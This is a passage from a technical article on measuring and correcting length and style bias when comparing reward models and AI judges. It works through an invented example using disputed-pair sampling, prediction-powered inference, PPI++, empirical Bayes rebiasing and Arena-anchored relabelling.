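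In the invented example, A and B disagree on 20% of pairs, and the stored labels side with A on 52.5% of these. Suppose the team draws 200 of the disputed pairs at random and labels them again with much more care. The new labels side with B on 125 pairs, or 62.5%, and with A on 37.5%:

B's lead = 20% × (62.5% − 37.5%) = 5 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 7.7 points. If the team had spread the 200 labels over all its pairs, only about 40 would have been on disputed pairs, and the interval would have run from about −1 to 11. The team would have needed about 1,000 labels spread this way to match the precision of the disputed sample.

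If B's true lead is five points, about 125 labels on disputed pairs give the team an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A two-point lead would require nearly 800 labels. The team can find disputed pairs without any labels by running both reward models on new responses and keeping the pairs on which they disagree. The prompts should resemble those that users send.

This sample measures the gap between A and B but not the accuracy of either. If both models prefer the same bad answer, that pair never enters the sample. Comparing B with C requires a new set of disputed pairs.

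Some methods also choose which items an expert should label. The method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) requests one label at a time and updates its choice of the best model after each. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) extends an older method, which compares two models on a fixed labelling budget, to every pair of candidates. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that choosing the items can bias the result, but weighting can correct for this. For example, if a team draws pairs with a large difference in length twice as often as others, each of those pairs should count half as much.

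### What makes a label trusted

To avoid repeating the old bias, the team has to change whatever led the original annotators to overrate length.

The safest labels come from checking the response against something outside it, for example by running its code or looking up its facts. But these checks show only whether an answer is correct, and two correct answers can differ in usefulness.

Judging whether a response is useful takes time and often expertise. An annotator in a hurry may take length as a sign of effort, while an expert with twenty minutes can find a mistake several paragraphs in. But experts may also like detail more than users do.

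The team can also hide the length cue by shortening the longer answer or by reducing both answers to lists of claims. Someone should compare each rewrite with its original in case it lost something useful. Making the lengths equal also hides padding, which is a fault, so the team needs to ask separately whether the extra text in the longer original would help the user.

Using separate criteria makes that judgment easier to inspect. Annotators can record whether each claim is true, whether the answer covers the question, and whether anything in it is unnecessary. The team then combines these judgments using a rule it fixed beforehand. The rule still reflects a choice about how much brevity matters, but other people can see that choice and dispute it.

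Annotators should not see the stored label or know which response each reward model scores higher. Hiding the models' names is not enough in the example. A scores the longer response higher in 87.5% of the disputed pairs, so an annotator who knows what the correction was for could usually guess which choice favours B.

### Testing the new labels

The team can mix in pairs for which it already knows the better response. Some should pair a concise answer with a padded version of it, and others a complete answer with a shorter version that omits a necessary step. Annotators who always choose the shorter response would get the first kind right and the second kind wrong. If the annotators never choose the padded version in 30 pairs of the first kind, their true rate of doing so is probably below 10%.

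Any remaining preference for length would mostly help A, so it is unlikely to explain B's win. The greater danger is that annotators become too strict about padding after the team warns them about it. If they always chose the shorter response, they would side with B on 87.5% of the disputed pairs. B's five-point lead would disappear if 25 of the 200 labels wrongly favoured B, and about a dozen such errors would make it statistically insignificant.

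Labelling part of the sample by two methods, such as fact-checking and expert judgement of length-matched answers, also helps because the methods have different weaknesses.

Sometimes annotators can't tell which answer is better. They should be able to record this, and the team should then work out the two extreme cases. Suppose they can't judge 40 of the 200 pairs and side with B on 100 of the other 160. Before allowing for sampling error, B's lead is 0 points if A was right on all 40 and 8 points if B was. Dropping those pairs would again give 5 points, but that assumes they resemble the others.

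If most of the pairs are like this, a trusted sample can't settle the choice. Statistical correction doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't create agreement where human raters have none (Arawjo, 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). The team can instead test the models on tasks with checkable answers and limit its claims to those tasks.

### Combining cheap and trusted labels

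A team with a few hundred trusted labels may also have thousands of biased ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the trusted sample to measure the average error of the cheap labels:

estimate = mean of cheap labels + mean of (trusted label − cheap label)

The first mean comes from a large sample with only cheap labels, and the second from a small sample with both cheap and trusted labels. On average, the bias in the cheap labels raises the first mean and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels when the two means are added. The team doesn't need to know whether the bias concerns length or something else.

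Suppose an AI judge with the same preferences as the original annotators labels another 4,000 disputed pairs and picks B in 47.5% of them. On the 200 pairs with trusted labels, the judge picks B 94 times, while the trusted labels favor B 125 times. The judge's rate is therefore too low by 31/200, or 15.5 percentage points. Adding this to 47.5% gives an estimate of 63%, which puts B ahead by 5.2 points.

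The 95% interval for the estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the cheap labels / N)

where n is the number of trusted labels and N the size of the large sample. If all 31 disagreements are pairs on which the judge sides with A and the trusted label with B, the variance of the differences is 0.131 and that of the cheap labels is 0.249. The interval for B's lead is then 3.1 to 7.3 points, narrower than the 2.3 to 7.7 from the trusted labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 327 trusted labels.

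The method requires the trusted pairs to be a random sample from the same population as the pairs with cheap labels. If annotators skip the hard pairs, the measured error applies only to the easy ones. The judge must not be tuned on the trusted labels, because it would then look more accurate on those pairs than elsewhere. The trusted labels must also be right on average, because the method carries any bias in them into the estimate.

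A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a refinement, PPI++, which multiplies the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which makes the estimate as precise as one based on about 405 trusted labels instead of 200. When Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image-recognition models, using each model's own confidence in place of a judge's labels, the gain was equivalent to having about 50% more human labels.

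### Correcting AI judges

Arawjo uses simulated scores for feedback written in two styles to show that such a correction can reverse a verdict. The plainer style was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the AI judge rewarded length and the plainer style was shorter. On 60 items, the judge scored the plainer style 0.08 points lower. After correction with trusted labels on 15 items per style, the plainer style led by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with those labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which most evaluators would find reassuring. In repeated draws, the correction reversed the verdict only about 63% of the time, so 15 labels per style were often too few. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition.

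A second test used real scores for 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters found no significant difference in quality between topics, but the average scores of six AI judges differed highly significantly. With 30 trusted labels per topic, the corrected test detected a difference in 5% of 300 repeated draws, the rate expected by chance.

In simulations with ratings on a fixed scale, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that such judges have little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. High agreement does make the judge more useful once the team has corrected its scores. With r as the correlation between cheap and trusted labels and N now counting all the items that the judge scored,

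effective number of trusted labels = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

With 30 trusted labels, 300 judge scores and an r² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 47. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when r² is about 0.4 or higher, and not worth the trouble when it is below 0.2.

The cheap labels don't have to be in the same units as the final score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects search-quality measures that score all the results for a query, while people judge single documents. A team whose annotators judge separate criteria has a similar mismatch between its labels and its score.

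A different correction estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then uses those rates and the judge's overall acceptance rate to estimate the true share of right answers. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), this remains unbiased on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Under that condition, a team could save labels by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for other models.

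*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which this shortcut made an AI judge's error larger. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the reused correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval well below zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. PPI++ with separate trusted labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

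A judge that rewards length will also make different errors on the answers that A prefers than on those that B prefers. The disputed sample doesn't require applying one model's correction to the other, because each trusted label in it applies to both models.

### When the bias is probably small

As with the customer groups that Persson and colleagues studied, it may be better to subtract only part of a measured bias when the true bias is small and the estimate is noisy. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, learn how much to subtract from many similar comparisons. In the simplest version, where biases are normally distributed around zero,

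fraction to subtract = variance of true biases / (variance of true biases + variance of the error in measuring this bias)

One test of the idea used 298 comparisons between language models from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. A reward model provided the automatic labels, and 20% of the human votes served as the trusted ones. The 90% intervals based on the reward model's labels alone missed the human win rate in 65% of comparisons. A version of the new method that assumed normally distributed biases missed it in 11%, close to the intended 10%, and its intervals were 23% narrower than those of PPI++. A more flexible version produced intervals 27% narrower than those of PPI++ but missed the win rate in 15% of comparisons.

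Partial subtraction is risky when judging a debiasing method because the bias in that comparison may be unusually large. In the example, the cheap labels understate B's lead by an estimated 6.2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If biases in the team's earlier comparisons had a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula would subtract only half the measured bias, and B's estimated lead would fall from 5.2 points to 2.1. Partial subtraction can be accurate on average over many comparisons and still fail on this one.

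*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses past human votes from Arena to calibrate an automatic rater for a new language model whose own votes are still coming in. This works only if the rater's errors on the new model resemble its errors on the old ones. A policy trained with a length correction may write quite differently from its predecessors, so the team should collect at least some trusted labels on its answers.

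### Outside scores as an anchor

A team with no trusted labels of its own might compare its reward model with public rankings. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use Chatbot Arena's Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two scores gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%. The method has three steps:

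1. Collect answers to the same 20,000 prompts from a language model that the reward model seems to overrate and from a reference model.
2. Find the constant that, when added to the overrated model's scores, makes its predicted win rate match the one from Arena.
3. Relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them.

Training on the adjusted labels raised the average *RM-Bench* score of five reward models by 0.74 points, compared with 0.1 for training on the same pairs with unadjusted labels. The reward model that had differed most from Arena gained 1.6 points, while the one that had differed least lost 0.3. Zhu's group also trained a language model on the relabelled pairs, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 72.1% to 74.5%, compared with 72.3% after training on the unadjusted labels.

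Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method makes reward models less sensitive to style, but the results for the separate parts of *RM-Bench* are less clear. Accuracy on the Easy part rose for all five reward models, but on the Hard part, where the better response has the plainer style, it fell for three of them. Those three may have come to rely more on style.

The adjustment also reversed some preferences in the training pairs. Emojis had appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, but appeared only 0.61 times as often after the adjustment. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87, while the ratio for length barely changed. The Elo scores can't show whether these reversals were overcorrections, because they determine only how often one language model should beat another, not which answers should win.

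Arena's scores may also contain the bias the team wants to remove, because its voters can reward length, formatting or flattery just as paid annotators can. Zhu and colleagues assume that the site's prompts represent real use and that its votes reflect human preferences. If voters overrate long answers as much as the reward model does, the two win rates will match and the method will not adjust for length. Arena is therefore more useful for finding biases peculiar to a team's own annotators than those its voters share.
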